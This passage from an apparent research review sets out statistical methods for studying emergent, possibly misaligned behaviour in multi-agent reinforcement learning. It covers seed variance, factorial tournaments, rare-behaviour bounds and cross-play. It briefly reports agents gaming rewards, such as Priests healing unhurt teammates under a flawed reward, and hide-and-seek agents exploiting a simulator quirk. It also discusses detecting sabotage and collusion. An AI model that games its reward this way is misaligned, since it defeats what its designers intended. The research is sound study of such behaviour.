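The variation between runs seems to depend on how firmly training specifies the behaviour. When the training examples contained the phrase "Thanks for the question" with no rule for when to use it, its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. A tournament agent's reward usually specifies winning but not how the agent should treat others, so conduct may well differ between runs with similar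 win rates. However, smaller experiments with two other model families, Gemma and Phi, did not show such a large spread.

### The design with 64 entrants

The hypothetical tournament of 64 entrants crosses 8 seeds with 4 data subsets and trains every combination twice. Let *Y* be some measure of an entrant's conduct, such as the percentage of matches in which it sabotages a teammate. All entrants should face the same panel of opponents, since otherwise differences between opponents would look like differences between entrants. The standard statistical model is then

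*Y* = mean + seed + data + interaction + repeat error.

The mean is the recipe's average level of sabotage. The seed term is how much a given seed raises or lowers sabotage on every subset, and the data term is how much a given subset raises or lowers it for every seed. Suppose seed 1 leads to 10% sabotage on subset A and 30% on subset B, and seed 2 leads to 20% on A. If the two effects add, seed 2 should lead to 40% on B. If it leads to 80%, the extra 40 points are interaction, an effect specific to that combination of seed and subset.

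Repeat error is the variation that remains between two runs with the same seed and data. Researchers can estimate its variance by taking half the squared difference between the two runs in each pair and averaging over all 32 pairs. Some of this variance may be evaluation noise, meaning luck in the matches rather than a difference between the agents, so researchers should also measure each frozen entrant twice. *Memory or a Clock?* uses a model of the same form for seeds and maps, but its last term contains only evaluation noise.

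The split between seed variation and repeat variation depends on whether the software is deterministic. If it is fully deterministic and the hardware and configuration stay the same, the two repeats are identical, so the repeat error is zero and the tournament has only 32 distinct entrants. If rounding varies freely and training is as unstable as in Summers and Dinneen's experiments, two runs with the same seed may differ as much as two runs with different seeds. The seed term will then be close to zero, even though chance still affects the results, because the seed controls little of that variation.

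The effect of a seed also depends on the code and data. Seed 3 sets a sequence of random numbers, and the code determines what each number does. If a programmer adds a line that draws an extra random number, every later draw gets the next number in the sequence instead. If the data changes, the same shuffle puts different examples first. "Seed 3 produces saboteurs" is therefore not a meaningful finding about the recipe. The variance among seeds is more useful because it indicates how much a new seed might change the result.

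Sharing seeds and subsets has a price in precision. If the researchers treat both as random samples, the variance of the tournament's average is

σ²(seed)/8 + σ²(data)/4 + σ²(interaction)/32 + σ²(repeat)/64.

Suppose each of the four sources has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the average is then about 6.5 points, but a researcher who treated the 64 entrants as independent would report 2.5 points. The average is only as precise as one from between nine and ten independent runs, mainly because there are only four subsets.

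The data term belongs in the standard error only if the researchers want to generalise to other data. If their claim covers only these four subsets, the standard error falls to about 4.1 points. *Memory or a Clock?* makes the same distinction for maps, whose variance matters for claims about new maps but cancels when all runs share a fixed set.

### Replaying a match, replaying training and reproducing a finding

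Replaying a match means running the same frozen entrants through the same game again. In Hawili and colleagues' combat game, the rules and starting positions are not random, so chance enters only through the players' choices and any random draw of map, line-up or starting end. If researchers record those draws and the random numbers behind the players' choices, they can go back to the moment before an act of sabotage, change one thing, such as a teammate's position, and see whether the sabotage still happens.

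Language models are harder to replay. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that a model's output can change with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the number of requests processed together, even if the model always picks its most probable next word. The paper presents software that makes the model's main matrix calculations give identical results on three types of GPU. Experimenters without such software should store every message and move so that they can reconstruct what happened even if the model would now answer differently.

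Replaying a training run means repeating it so exactly that it produces the same agent. Researchers can stop a replay at any point and test the unfinished agent to find out when a behaviour began. Replaying requires deterministic arithmetic, which slows training by amounts that vary a lot. Summers and Dinneen reported a slowdown of about 15% for the software library they tested. Zhuang and colleagues measured 101% to 211% of the normal GPU time for ten common networks on an older chip, and 746% in their worst test.

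Neither kind of replay can show that a finding holds for the training recipe rather than for a single run. If a run produced a saboteur by accident, a perfect replay will produce the same saboteur every time. To reproduce the finding, researchers need new runs with new seeds and, if the claim is meant to cover other data, new data too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly calls for measured variance and conclusions that don't depend on one hidden seed, not for bit-identical results.

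*Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) made training deterministic but did not remove the uncertainty about data. Its method replaces random initial weights and random shuffling with fixed schemes, so independent runs on the same data produce exactly the same network. Results still varied when the data was split differently, with a standard deviation of 0.012 under ordinary seeded shuffling and 0.031 under the fixed ordering. Each figure comes from only three splits, so the increase may be chance.

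### How many runs it takes to see a rare behaviour

If a behaviour arises in a fraction *p* of independent runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a behaviour that arises in 5% of runs, the chance is 34% with 8 runs and 96% with 64.

The same formula bounds the behaviour's true frequency when no run shows it. If all 64 independent runs are clean, the 95% upper bound is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)⁶⁴ = 0.05, or about 4.6%. With eight clean runs, the bound is 31%. Ruling out a frequency above 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 clean runs. One positive run in 64 also leaves the frequency uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.04% to 8.4%.

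These figures require independent runs, which the factorial design doesn't provide. How much it matters depends on what causes the behaviour:

| What determines the behaviour | Independent draws among the 64 entrants | Chance of seeing it, if 5% of draws cause it | 95% upper bound if nobody shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data subset alone | 4 | 19% | 53% |
| Seed alone | 8 | 34% | 31% |
| Combination of seed and subset | 32 | 81% | 8.9% |
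| Differences between all runs, including repeats | 64 | 96% | 4.6% |

If the data alone determines whether an agent becomes a saboteur, all 64 entrants could behave well even if half of all possible subsets would produce saboteurs. Giving every entrant its own seed and its own draw of data would avoid this problem, but then researchers couldn't tell whether the seed or the data was responsible for a behaviour. It probably makes sense to start with fully independent runs to see which behaviours appear, then use the factorial design to find their cause.

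A trait can also go undetected because the matches don't bring it out. If a run with the trait has only a 50% chance of showing it in the tournament, the chance of seeing a trait present in 5% of runs in a sample of 64 independent runs falls from 96% to 80%. If no run shows the trait, the upper bound on its frequency doubles to about 9%. A bracket makes this worse because half the entrants play only once and so have fewer chances to show the trait.

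### Why more matches don't help much

Extra matches can't make up for a small number of training runs. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the admission rate had a standard deviation of 18.9 percentage points across runs. An average over four such runs has a standard error of about 9.5 points, even if each model attempts a million problems. With 20 runs, the standard error is about 4.2 points.

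Extra matches sometimes add no information. *Summarizing Strategy Card Game AI Competition* (Kowalski and Miernik, 2023) describes a contest in which each pair of programs played ten games with the same decks and random seed. Kowalski and Miernik note that two deterministic programs would get the same result in all ten.

Pairings cause a less obvious version of the problem. Eight runs of a two-player game form 28 pairs, or 56 if it matters who plays which role. Each run appears in 14 of those 56, so the scores aren't independent. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the average over all pairs is still a fair estimate of how well two random runs play together, but that this dependence makes the usual formula for its standard error wrong.

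They propose using each run in only one pairing. Run 1 plays run 2, run 3 plays run 4, and so on, with each pair's score averaged over both assignments of roles. The estimate from *m* pairs is the mean of their scores, and its standard error is the standard deviation of those scores divided by √*m*. For a game with *n* players, *m* groups require *m* × *n* runs.

Suppose seven of eight runs score 20 with one another, and the eighth scores 0 with everyone. The average over all pairs is 15, and the usual formula gives a standard error of about 1.2. Under the proposed method, the four scores are 20, 20, 20 and 0, which also average 15 but have a standard error of 5. If one run in eight is typically incompatible like this, the correct standard error for the all-pairs average is about 4.1, more than three times what the usual formula gives.

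Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, used this method to compare implementations of one training algorithm, with eight seeds for each. In one implementation, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker players. Wolski and colleagues argue that those three would take part in a disproportionate number of pairings if every player played every other. This objection isn't quite right, because 18 of the 28 pairs (64%) would include a weak player, and random one-time pairings would include the same share on average. The method's advantage is that its error bars accurately reflect the uncertainty in the results.

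The drawback is the computing time required. Forkel and colleagues still used the usual formula for their own main results, partly because a single training run on the card game Hanabi took more than 40 hours. Researchers who have already played a full round robin can keep the all-pairs average and estimate its error by resampling whole runs, together with all their matches, rather than individual matches.

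For misaligned behaviour between two agents, such as collusion, 64 independent runs can be split into 32 independent pairs. If none of these pairs colludes, the 95% upper bound on the share of all pairs that would collude is 8.9%. A round robin's 2,016 matches are much better for discovering whether any pair colludes, but the bound can't be calculated as if they were 2,016 independent observations.

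### What makes a pattern stable

A behaviour can be stable in three ways, and researchers should report each. The first is stability across runs, measured by the share of runs that show the behaviour. If 12 of 64 independent entrants sabotage teammates, the estimated rate is 19%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 30%. This assumes the researchers fixed their threshold for sabotage in advance.

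Researchers have to report the size of the effect for each run, because averages can hide it. In the main experiment by Feng and colleagues, ten runs ended with a higher admission rate than the starting model and ten with a lower one, and some ended very far from it. The average rate fell only from 68% in the starting model to 63% after reinforcement learning. Wolski and colleagues found that scores between separately trained partners tend to fall into several clusters, so an average may lie between clusters, at a score no pair obtained.

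A pattern should also persist against new opponents. An entrant that sabotages its teammates only against entrant 17 may be reacting to a quirk of entrant 17, and both agents could be unusual results of the training recipe. Researchers can test this by freezing the suspected saboteurs and matching them with entrants from a second batch of runs that wasn't used to identify the behaviour.

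## Competitions between trained teams

### Simulated soccer and hide-and-seek

Liu, Lever and colleagues at DeepMind ran an early tournament between trained teams, described in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019). They trained agents to play two-a-side soccer in a physics simulator. Each match ended at the first goal or after 45 seconds.

The agents trained in populations of 32. For each training match, the program picked four agents at random, so every agent kept meeting new teammates and opponents. If an agent's expected win rate against another fell below 47%, the program could replace its network and some of its training settings with copies of the other agent's, sometimes slightly altered. Because the agents practise together and copy each other, a whole population is a single training run.

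Agents earned rewards for goals, for running towards the ball and for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal, but not for passing itself. Early in training, both teammates chased the ball. Later they spread out, and passes of more than 10 metres became as common as interceptions over that distance. The researchers set up a test in which one player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it, and a teammate waited on the left or the right. After 5 billion training steps, the player completed no passes in 100 attempts with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. After 80 billion steps, it completed 76 and 56, respectively.

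Liu and colleagues then ran a round robin of 50,000 matches between the best teams from five populations. Each population used a different version of the training method (for example, some agents had a memory of earlier moments in the match), so the tournament compares five methods with one run of each. The winning version did less convincingly against a separate panel of three older teams. These three seemed to form a cycle. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B 71.1% against C, and C 65.3% against A. Elo ratings, which can't represent cycles, put B first and A fifth among the ten teams that the panel came from.

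The study shows that passing can emerge without a reward for it, but not how reliably this happens. The researchers repeated one version of the training with three seeds to compare how the training settings changed, not to check whether all three populations learned to pass.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, also from 2019, is probably the best-known example of unplanned strategies. The researchers rewarded one team for staying out of sight and the other for finding it. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, the seekers learned to climb over the barricades with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place. The seekers then learned to stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, which the designers hadn't known their simulator allowed.

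### A tournament with nine entrants

Hawili and colleagues' combat game, published in October 2026, has a much more carefully controlled tournament. Each team has five agents of different classes: a Mage, a Warrior, a Hunter, a Rogue and a Priest. The classes depend on each other. For example, only the Priest can heal, and the Warrior reduces damage to nearby teammates. A team scores one point for a kill, or two if the victim dies near its own starting end, and the first team to 20 points wins.

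The nine entrants were six teams trained by different learning methods and three scripted programs. Each of the 36 pairs played 200 games, for a total of 7,200, and the tournament took 8.2 minutes on one graphics card. The games came in twos, with the same map and random numbers but the teams' ends swapped, so neither side could benefit from where it started.

Starting with the first full season, in January 2027, the organisers will also wait until a challenger's training has finished before drawing the seed for its matches, so that teams can't prepare for particular random numbers. They will publish the seed with the results. The tournament with nine entrants was a trial season and used one fixed seed.

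Anyone with the same software and type of graphics card can replay the games exactly. When Hawili and colleagues ran the full tournament twice, all 7,200 games matched. They saved little more than the scores the first time, and later replayed every game with full measurement switched on. Exact replay would be very useful in a study of misaligned behaviour, because a researcher who thinks of a new measure after the tournament can apply it to the games already played.

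Exact repeatability also has the drawback that it can produce duplicate games. Five of the nine entrants never choose their actions at random, and the game itself contains no chance. When two of these five meet, only the map and the starting ends vary. With five maps and two ends, their 200 games should amount to ten different games played 20 times each. Ten of the 36 pairings are of this kind, so 2,000 of the 7,200 games include only about 100 distinct ones.

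The winning team was trained with recurrent IPPO, in which each agent has a memory and learns from its own observations. Its Elo rating was 1,441, against an average of 1,200, and all six learned teams finished above all three scripted ones. The 95% intervals for the ratings, calculated by resampling pairs of games 5,000 times, show how far the ratings might move if the same nine entrants played again.

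The intervals do not show what would happen if the researchers trained the teams again. Each learned entrant comes from a single training run, and for five of the six methods it was the strongest run from a search that tried every setting with three seeds. The ratings therefore describe selected runs, and retraining could change the order of the methods more than the intervals suggest. This problem remains under the rules for later seasons, because the organisers will run each submitted training script only once, so a method could still gain or lose its place through luck in training.

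### Testing 138 measures at once

Hawili and colleagues used the replayed games to ask which kinds of teamwork distinguish strong teams from weak ones. For each of 138 team measures, such as the average distance between teammates, they calculated the rank correlation with Elo rating across the nine entrants. They then calculated each measure's p-value, the probability that a random ordering of the nine ratings would give a correlation at least as strong.

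If none of the 138 measures were related to strength, about 7 of them (138 × 0.05) would still, on average, have p-values below 0.05, which researchers often treat as evidence of a real effect. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/138 ≈ 0.00036, the next smallest to be below 0.05/137, and so on until one fails.

Only one trend remained statistically significant, and only barely (p = 0.00035). The weaker the entrant, the larger the share of its kills that involved the Warrior's special ability. That share was 14% for the scripted programs and 3–4% for the learned teams, so the trend may mostly reflect the difference between scripted and learned play.

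Several trends that failed the test may well be real, but nine entrants aren't enough to establish them. Members of stronger teams stood closer together, where they can protect one another with their abilities, and their Priests used less healing on teammates who didn't need it. Each of these two trends has a p-value of 0.002 on its own and 0.27 after correction.

More games would not have helped, because the measurements for each entrant came from 1,600 games and were already very precise, but the correlation had only nine points. With seven entrants, no measure could have passed, because even a perfect match with the ranking, in either direction, has a p-value of 2/7! ≈ 0.0004, which is above the threshold.

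The problem is worse for a researcher looking for one strange entrant instead of a trend. The game records 11,192 measurements for each entrant, so searching 64 entrants for unusual values means 716,288 comparisons. If every measurement followed a normal distribution, about 45 values would be more than four standard deviations from the average by chance. An entrant with one extreme value is worth watching, but the value isn't evidence of anything yet.

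Some apparent coordination is also no greater than chance would produce. In three games against a human expert, the winning team used 57% of its special abilities within four moves of a teammate's. When the researchers shifted each agent's uses by a random number of moves, about 60% still fell that close together. The human, who controlled all five characters, reached 89%.

Retraining also helps here, because researchers can pick, say, three suspicious measures from the first tournament and test only those on the new entrants. The strictest threshold is then 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017, which is much easier to meet than 0.00036.

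### Strangers in the winning team

Hawili and colleagues also tested how much the winner's success depended on its own teammates. They replaced one of its five agents at a time with the agent of the same class from another learned team. With five classes and five other methods, this produced 25 altered teams. Each played all nine entrants 200 times, from the same starting conditions as the original team, so only the replacement differed.

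Of the 25 strangers, 24 made the results worse, by 0.8 to 7.2 points per game. Four of them made the winning team lose more games than it won.

A stranger's strength in its own team was a poor predictor of how well it fitted in. Some of the strangers that lost the most points came from the team that finished second in the tournament. That team's agents kept closer together than those of any other team, but when placed with the winner's agents they stood much farther away. Within each class, the strangers that stood farthest from their new teammates generally lost the most points, which makes sense because healing and protection have a short range. The winner's other four agents kept almost exactly to their usual positions and did not move to compensate.

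A Priest that stays too far from its new teammates to heal them is more likely to have habits incompatible with theirs than to be sabotaging them, because the same agent does well in its original team and gains nothing when the new team loses.

All the strangers came from other methods, so the test does not show how well agents from two runs of the same method would work together. The strangers that fitted in best came from the method most similar to the winner's, which used the same network design, observations and reward.

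### Which patterns return after retraining

Four other studies repeated multi-agent training, so they can show which patterns recur across runs. In each study, one run trained a whole group of agents together.

In *Territory Paint Wars*, two agents paint and lock the tiles of a 10 × 10 grid, and the one with more tiles after 250 steps wins. All ten runs of the final training recipe produced an agent that beat a random opponent more than half the time, but the agents' win rates varied, with a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points. Eight of the ten agents played only 100 test games, but luck in those games would account for less than a tenth of the variance, so most of the spread reflects real differences between runs.

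The paper's most striking result has much weaker support, because it comes from a single run of an earlier training recipe. Over 4,000 further games of training, the agent's win rate against a random opponent fell from 73.5% to 21.6%. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50%, because the two had adapted to each other and were getting worse at playing anyone else. Self-play scores can therefore stay steady while an agent gets much worse, but one run can't show how often this happens. The final recipe replaced the training partner with a random player in 20% of games. None of its ten runs ended below 55%, so the change probably helped.

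The same paper removes parts of the final recipe one at a time, with a single run for each. Without the reward for winning, the agent beat the random opponent in 87.1% of games, compared with 93.9% for the full recipe with the same seed. The ten runs differed enough that a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, studied much larger groups, with 448 "cooperators" and 192 "defectors" on a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators produce a resource that everyone consumes, and crowding lowers the payoff for everyone on a patch. The agents can't change type and learn only where to move. The main comparisons used ten training seeds for each condition.

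In every run of the main conditions in which cooperators learned, the cooperators gathered in clusters, and the agents' total payoff ended up lower than if they had all moved at random. The agents gained little from being near the resource, because the total supply was fixed, and lost much more through crowding.

In a third pattern, seen only in some groups, the clusters became bands that travelled around the ring together. This happened in none of the ten runs when both types learned at the same rate, and in all ten when cooperators learned four times as fast, for both pairs of learning rates tested. Nothing in the environment favours left or right, so the direction of travel is a convention.

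A pattern that appeared in all ten seeds was not necessarily permanent. When Zhang and Zhao continued training with five seeds under one of those two pairs of rates, the bands came and went and sometimes reversed direction. A pattern can therefore appear in every seed and still depend on when the researchers stopped training. The loss in total payoff was much more stable and remained in all of these longer runs.

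The study also shows why it is useful to test separately trained agents together. One group consisted of cooperators trained beside defectors that moved at random, and it earned a total payoff of 1,759. In a second group, cooperators and defectors both learned, and the total was 1,977. When the researchers put the cooperators from the first group with the defectors from the second, clustering nearly doubled and the total payoff fell to 883, a drop that neither group's earlier results had suggested.

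In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) ran the most repeats, training 300 separate populations of six agents on a game called Chicken Coop. In each round, the game pairs the agents at random, and each agent, given only its opponent's identity, plays "hawk" or "dove". A hawk that meets a dove gains 5 and the dove loses 2. Two hawks lose 10 each, and two doves get nothing.

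Rachum and colleagues report that all 300 populations settled into a dominance hierarchy. In each pair, one agent mostly played hawk and the other mostly gave way. The populations produced 248 different hierarchies, and the most common ones appeared only three times each.

Six agents can form 720 different hierarchies without cycles. If 300 populations had each picked one of these at random, they would have produced about 245 different ones on average, which is very close to the actual number. Which agent ends up on top therefore looks like pure chance. Chance does not seem to explain the lack of cycles, however. If a coin toss had settled each of the 15 pairwise relationships, only about 2% of hierarchies would have been free of cycles, but 231 of the 248 were.

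Rachum and colleagues also found that a hierarchy can spread. They put two experienced agents into a group with four untrained ones and then trained the newcomers. The newcomers typically reproduced 80% of the relationships their predecessors had formed, compared with 50% by chance. Two populations that had shared a few members could therefore appear to have discovered the same hierarchy independently.

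The overall outcome varied more in *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022), which trained groups of five agents to play a game of the same name. Four "crewmates" collect fuel for a ship while one secret "impostor" tries to freeze them. The crewmates can win by collecting enough fuel or by voting the impostor out. In five of ten runs with different seeds, the impostor ended up usually winning by freezing the crewmates. The crewmates ended up winning by vote in three runs and mainly by collecting enough fuel in the other two. Kopparapu and colleagues suggest that once one side wins quickly, the other gets too little useful experience to learn a response.

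The main pattern varied between runs, so a study with one seed could have reported any of the three outcomes as typical. Three seeds would not have been much better, because if the true rates are 50%, 30% and 20%, three runs would show all three outcomes only 18% of the time.

The amount of variation also depended on the training method. These agents had extra help identifying the impostor during training. When the researchers trained simpler agents without this help, all ten runs ended with the impostor freezing the crewmates. Other outcomes are therefore unlikely with the simpler method, but they could still occur in up to about 26% of runs. The researchers had also chosen the game's settings to produce as many different strategies as possible, so a typical game may produce fewer than three outcomes.

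### Limited evidence about misalignment

These experiments show a lot about how agents learn to coordinate and how much their strength varies, but much less about misaligned behaviour, partly because some of the games leave little room for it. Liu and colleagues switched off physical contact between players, which made fouls impossible. In the game of Hawili and colleagues, the software replaces an illegal move with standing still. The absence of fouls is therefore not evidence that these agents would follow a rule they could break.

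Much of the behaviour that sounds bad is also part of the game. The impostor in Hidden Agenda hides its role because the designers gave it that role, and playing hawk is one of two permitted moves in Chicken Coop.

The clearest conflict with the designers' intentions happened before the tournament. While Hawili and colleagues were developing the reward for their combat game, teams learned to hide at their own end of the map, and Priests spent most of their healing on teammates at full health. An early version of the reward gave credit for all healing, useful or not. The researchers noticed both problems partly through the team measures and changed the reward before training the final entrants, so the tournament can't show how common the original behaviour was.

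The crowding in the public-goods study is closer to a harmful pattern that repeated training has confirmed. Each agent's reward counted its own losses from crowding but not the losses it caused others. When Zhang and Zhao also subtracted those losses from each agent's reward during training, the total payoff with equal learning rates rose from 1,977 to 2,203, about the same as under random movement. The reward therefore explains most of the harm. But the designers had trained each agent to pursue its own payoff, so it's debatable whether the agents were misaligned.

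A contest designed to study misalignment would need to give entrants a forbidden option that they can take and benefit from. In the combat game, for instance, researchers could let illegal moves succeed and log them, or privately reward one agent when a teammate dies. They could then retrain the teams many times and count the runs in which agents learn to take the option.

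## Cooperation between agents from separate training runs

To test whether agents from different training runs can work together, researchers pair the agent from each run with the agent from every other run and record the scores in a cross-play matrix. For example, two robots that meet in a narrow corridor might score 10 if both keep to their own right or both to their own left, and 0 if they collide. Five training runs of the same recipe might produce three robots that keep right and two that keep left.

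| | Run 1 (right) | Run 2 (right) | Run 3 (right) | Run 4 (left) | Run 5 (left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (right) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 2 (right) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 3 (right) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 4 (left) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Run 5 (left) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which average 10. The other 20 cells hold the cross-play scores. Eight of them are 10 and the rest are 0, so they average 4. The gap of 6 points measures how much the robots rely on private conventions. In general, if *J(i, j)* is the score when run *i* takes the first role and run *j* the second, the gap for *S* runs is

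(1/*S*) Σ *J(i, i)* − (1/(*S*(*S* − 1))) Σ *J(i, j)*,

where the second sum covers all pairs with *i* ≠ *j*.

A gap of zero doesn't always mean agents are good partners. Robots that crash into everyone, including their own training partners, also have a gap of zero. So do five robots that all keep right because of a quirk in their shared code, even though they would crash into a robot from another laboratory that keeps left.

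### How Other-Play removes arbitrary choices

The test comes from Hanabi experiments by Hu and colleagues, who also introduced Other-Play, a training method that randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of a game.

In a second version of the lever game, nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine, so agents from separate runs average about 0.11 points when paired. Under Other-Play, the program shuffles the nine identical levers separately for each player before every game, so an agent that always pulls "lever 4" matches its partner only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent, so it stays in place and both players can choose it every time. Training therefore settles on the 0.9 lever.

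Self-play trains a pair of policies to maximise their expected score *J*(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead maximises the average of *J*(π¹, φ(π²)) over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged.

In Hanabi, players can't see their own cards, so they give each other hints about colours and numbers. The five colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them during training. An agent can't learn that a red hint means "discard your first card" if its partner may see that hint as blue.

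Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three seeds per design. Two of the methods also trained agents to predict whether their own cards were playable.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| Card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
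| Other-Play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Self-play scores barely differ between the methods, so they give no hint of the large differences in cross-play.

A single run can also have a large effect on the average score. With Other-Play alone, removing the worst agent raises the average from 15.32 to 18.28, so that agent averaged only about 0.5 points with the other 11. Other-Play can't prevent every private convention. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours doesn't disrupt this rule because it treats them all alike.

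An agent that does well with agents from other training runs may still do badly with other kinds of partner. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play with two agents. The first was trained by ordinary self-play and averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seeds, but averaged 9.15 with the club members. The second, trained with Other-Play and card prediction, averaged 15.75 with the same people, so any lack of skill among the club members doesn't fully explain the first agent's low score.

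### Changing the code as well as the seed

Agents from different laboratories would usually differ in their code too. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues tested whether differences in code make cooperation harder. They produced 22 implementations of Other-Play for the cooperative card game Yokai, varying details such as network type, initial weights and learning-rate schedule. They trained each implementation with eight seeds, which produced 176 policies.

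They discarded 11 implementations whose average self-play score was below 5, because a low cross-play score would mean little if the agents couldn't play the game. Among the other 11, agents from different seeds of the same implementation averaged 4.89 together (95% interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). The intervals are based on the method described earlier, which uses each run in only one pairing.

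For these agents, changing both the code and the seed had almost the same effect as changing only the seed. If the two averages are independent, the true difference could still be about 0.3 points, but that is small compared with the gaps in Hanabi. Researchers can therefore have some confidence in the much easier test of retraining the same code with new seeds.

The result covers one game, one underlying learning algorithm and one method of training for coordination. Other-Play is also a favourable case, because its purpose is to stop agents from settling on arbitrary conventions. Ordinary self-play might be more sensitive to changes in the code. Since half of the implementations failed the self-play test, a laboratory that writes its own version may produce an agent that cooperates poorly for reasons unrelated to conventions.

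Scores between runs fall into clusters, as in the corridor example, so an experiment needs enough seeds to find all the clusters. If one run in ten learns a different convention, an experiment with eight seeds has a 43% chance of missing it. Adding seeds is slow, since each took up to nine hours to train on one graphics card.

Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, use such clusters to identify conventions. One of their methods compares agents' rows in the cross-play matrix and groups those that get similar scores with the same partners. In the corridor example, it would put runs 1, 2 and 3 in one group and runs 4 and 5 in another. The researchers must choose the number of groups. Because the method uses only scores, it could group an honest agent with a cheat if both score equally well with the same partners.

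### Incompatible teams and compatible drivers

Agents trained with the same method can cooperate less well when their training runs used different random seeds. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) trained teams for battles in the video game StarCraft II and for a chase with three predators and one prey. They used five learning methods with several seeds each, then formed mixed teams from agents trained with the same method but different seeds. The mixed teams generally scored lower than teams that had trained together.

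This doesn't show how often the problem occurs, because the researchers wanted teammates with different conventions and chose tasks where the drop was significant. They kept five tasks and ruled out at least four others, including a battle between two groups of eight marines.

A driving experiment found no such drop. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated driver to imitate human driving in one city, then adapted it to another through self-play, using only a map and basic traffic information. For each of three pairs of cities, they repeated the self-play stage with five seeds and tested all 25 pairings of the resulting drivers.

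Drivers did about as well with drivers from other training runs (cross-play) as with their own training partners (self-play). At one point in the training from Boston to Singapore, they reached their destinations 92.7% of the time in both cases. Most differences at other points were less than half a percentage point.

All five runs began with the same imitation driver, and training penalised departures from its behaviour. The researchers credit this shared starting point for the lack of private conventions, which is plausible but untested. They also trained drivers from scratch, but the cross-play results cover only those that began with the imitation driver.

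All five runs could also have learned the same convention, which cross-play between them would not reveal. In another test, the trained driver controlled one car while the others followed recorded human routes without reacting to it, and the driver's success rate fell. The researchers suggest that it had learned to merge and yield in ways that rely on other cars cooperating. However, cars that can't react are harder for any driver to deal with, so the lower success rate is weak evidence of a shared convention.

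### What makes conventions diverge

Conventions can diverge most between training runs when a task has several equally good solutions and nothing favours one of them. Hidden information makes divergence more likely, because agents need signals and can give the same signal different meanings. Driving leaves less room for divergence, because the road layout and the direction of traffic rule out many alternatives.

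Some conventions are also easier to discover than others. Sriraman and colleagues built a matching game in which some conventions included more of the available actions, and agents trained in the ordinary way learned these far more often. Agents from a small set of runs could therefore agree almost entirely, even though there is a rarer convention that none of them learned.

Private conventions lower scores less when a team can win without close coordination. In Wang, Durugkar and colleagues' experiment, teams trained with the VDN method scored 17.2 out of 20 in self-play when five marines fought six, but averaged 10.6 when mixed with teams from the other four methods. When ten marines fought eleven, the score fell only from 19.9 to 18.1. The larger battle may leave more room for mistakes, although these teams differed in training method as well as seed.

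Agents can score poorly in cross-play because of gaps in their training experience, not only because their conventions differ. In Overcooked, a popular test of cooperation, agents prepare meals together in a small kitchen. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) found that failures with new partners came largely from poor coverage of the game's possible situations. A new partner may leave the pots and ingredients in an arrangement that the agent never encountered in training, so the agent hasn't learned how to respond. In the paper's new version of the game, where agents have different information and some events are random, experience of every situation was not enough for good cooperation.

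Agents that can adapt during a match may overcome a clash of conventions, but they can also stall when paired with each other. Sriraman and colleagues tested a task in which two agents build an object and must agree on the order in which to use their tools. When all solutions earned the same reward, agents trained with one existing method scored 88 out of 100 with partners that followed a fixed convention. With partners that could adapt to several conventions, they scored 9, as each agent repeated non-committal actions while it waited for the other to choose.

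Sriraman and colleagues trained their own agents with both fixed and adaptable partners. These agents learned to try a better convention for a few moves and give way if the partner didn't follow. When some conventions gave higher rewards than others, this strategy typically improved results with adaptable partners by 10–50% and reduced them by up to 5% with fixed ones.

### Strangers with different interests

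In all these games, partners either share one score or have little reason to harm each other. Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of test games, also includes mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly conflict. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) describes over 80 tests in which trained agents play a game they know with players they haven't encountered before.

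The agents under test are the "focal" population, and the strangers are the "background" population. In "visitor mode", the focal agents are a minority and may have to fit in with the strangers' customs. In "resident mode", they are the majority and must keep cooperating when a few strangers arrive. A third mode fills every place with copies of one focal agent, which exposes agents that do well only if others take on different roles. The main score is the average reward of the focal agents alone.

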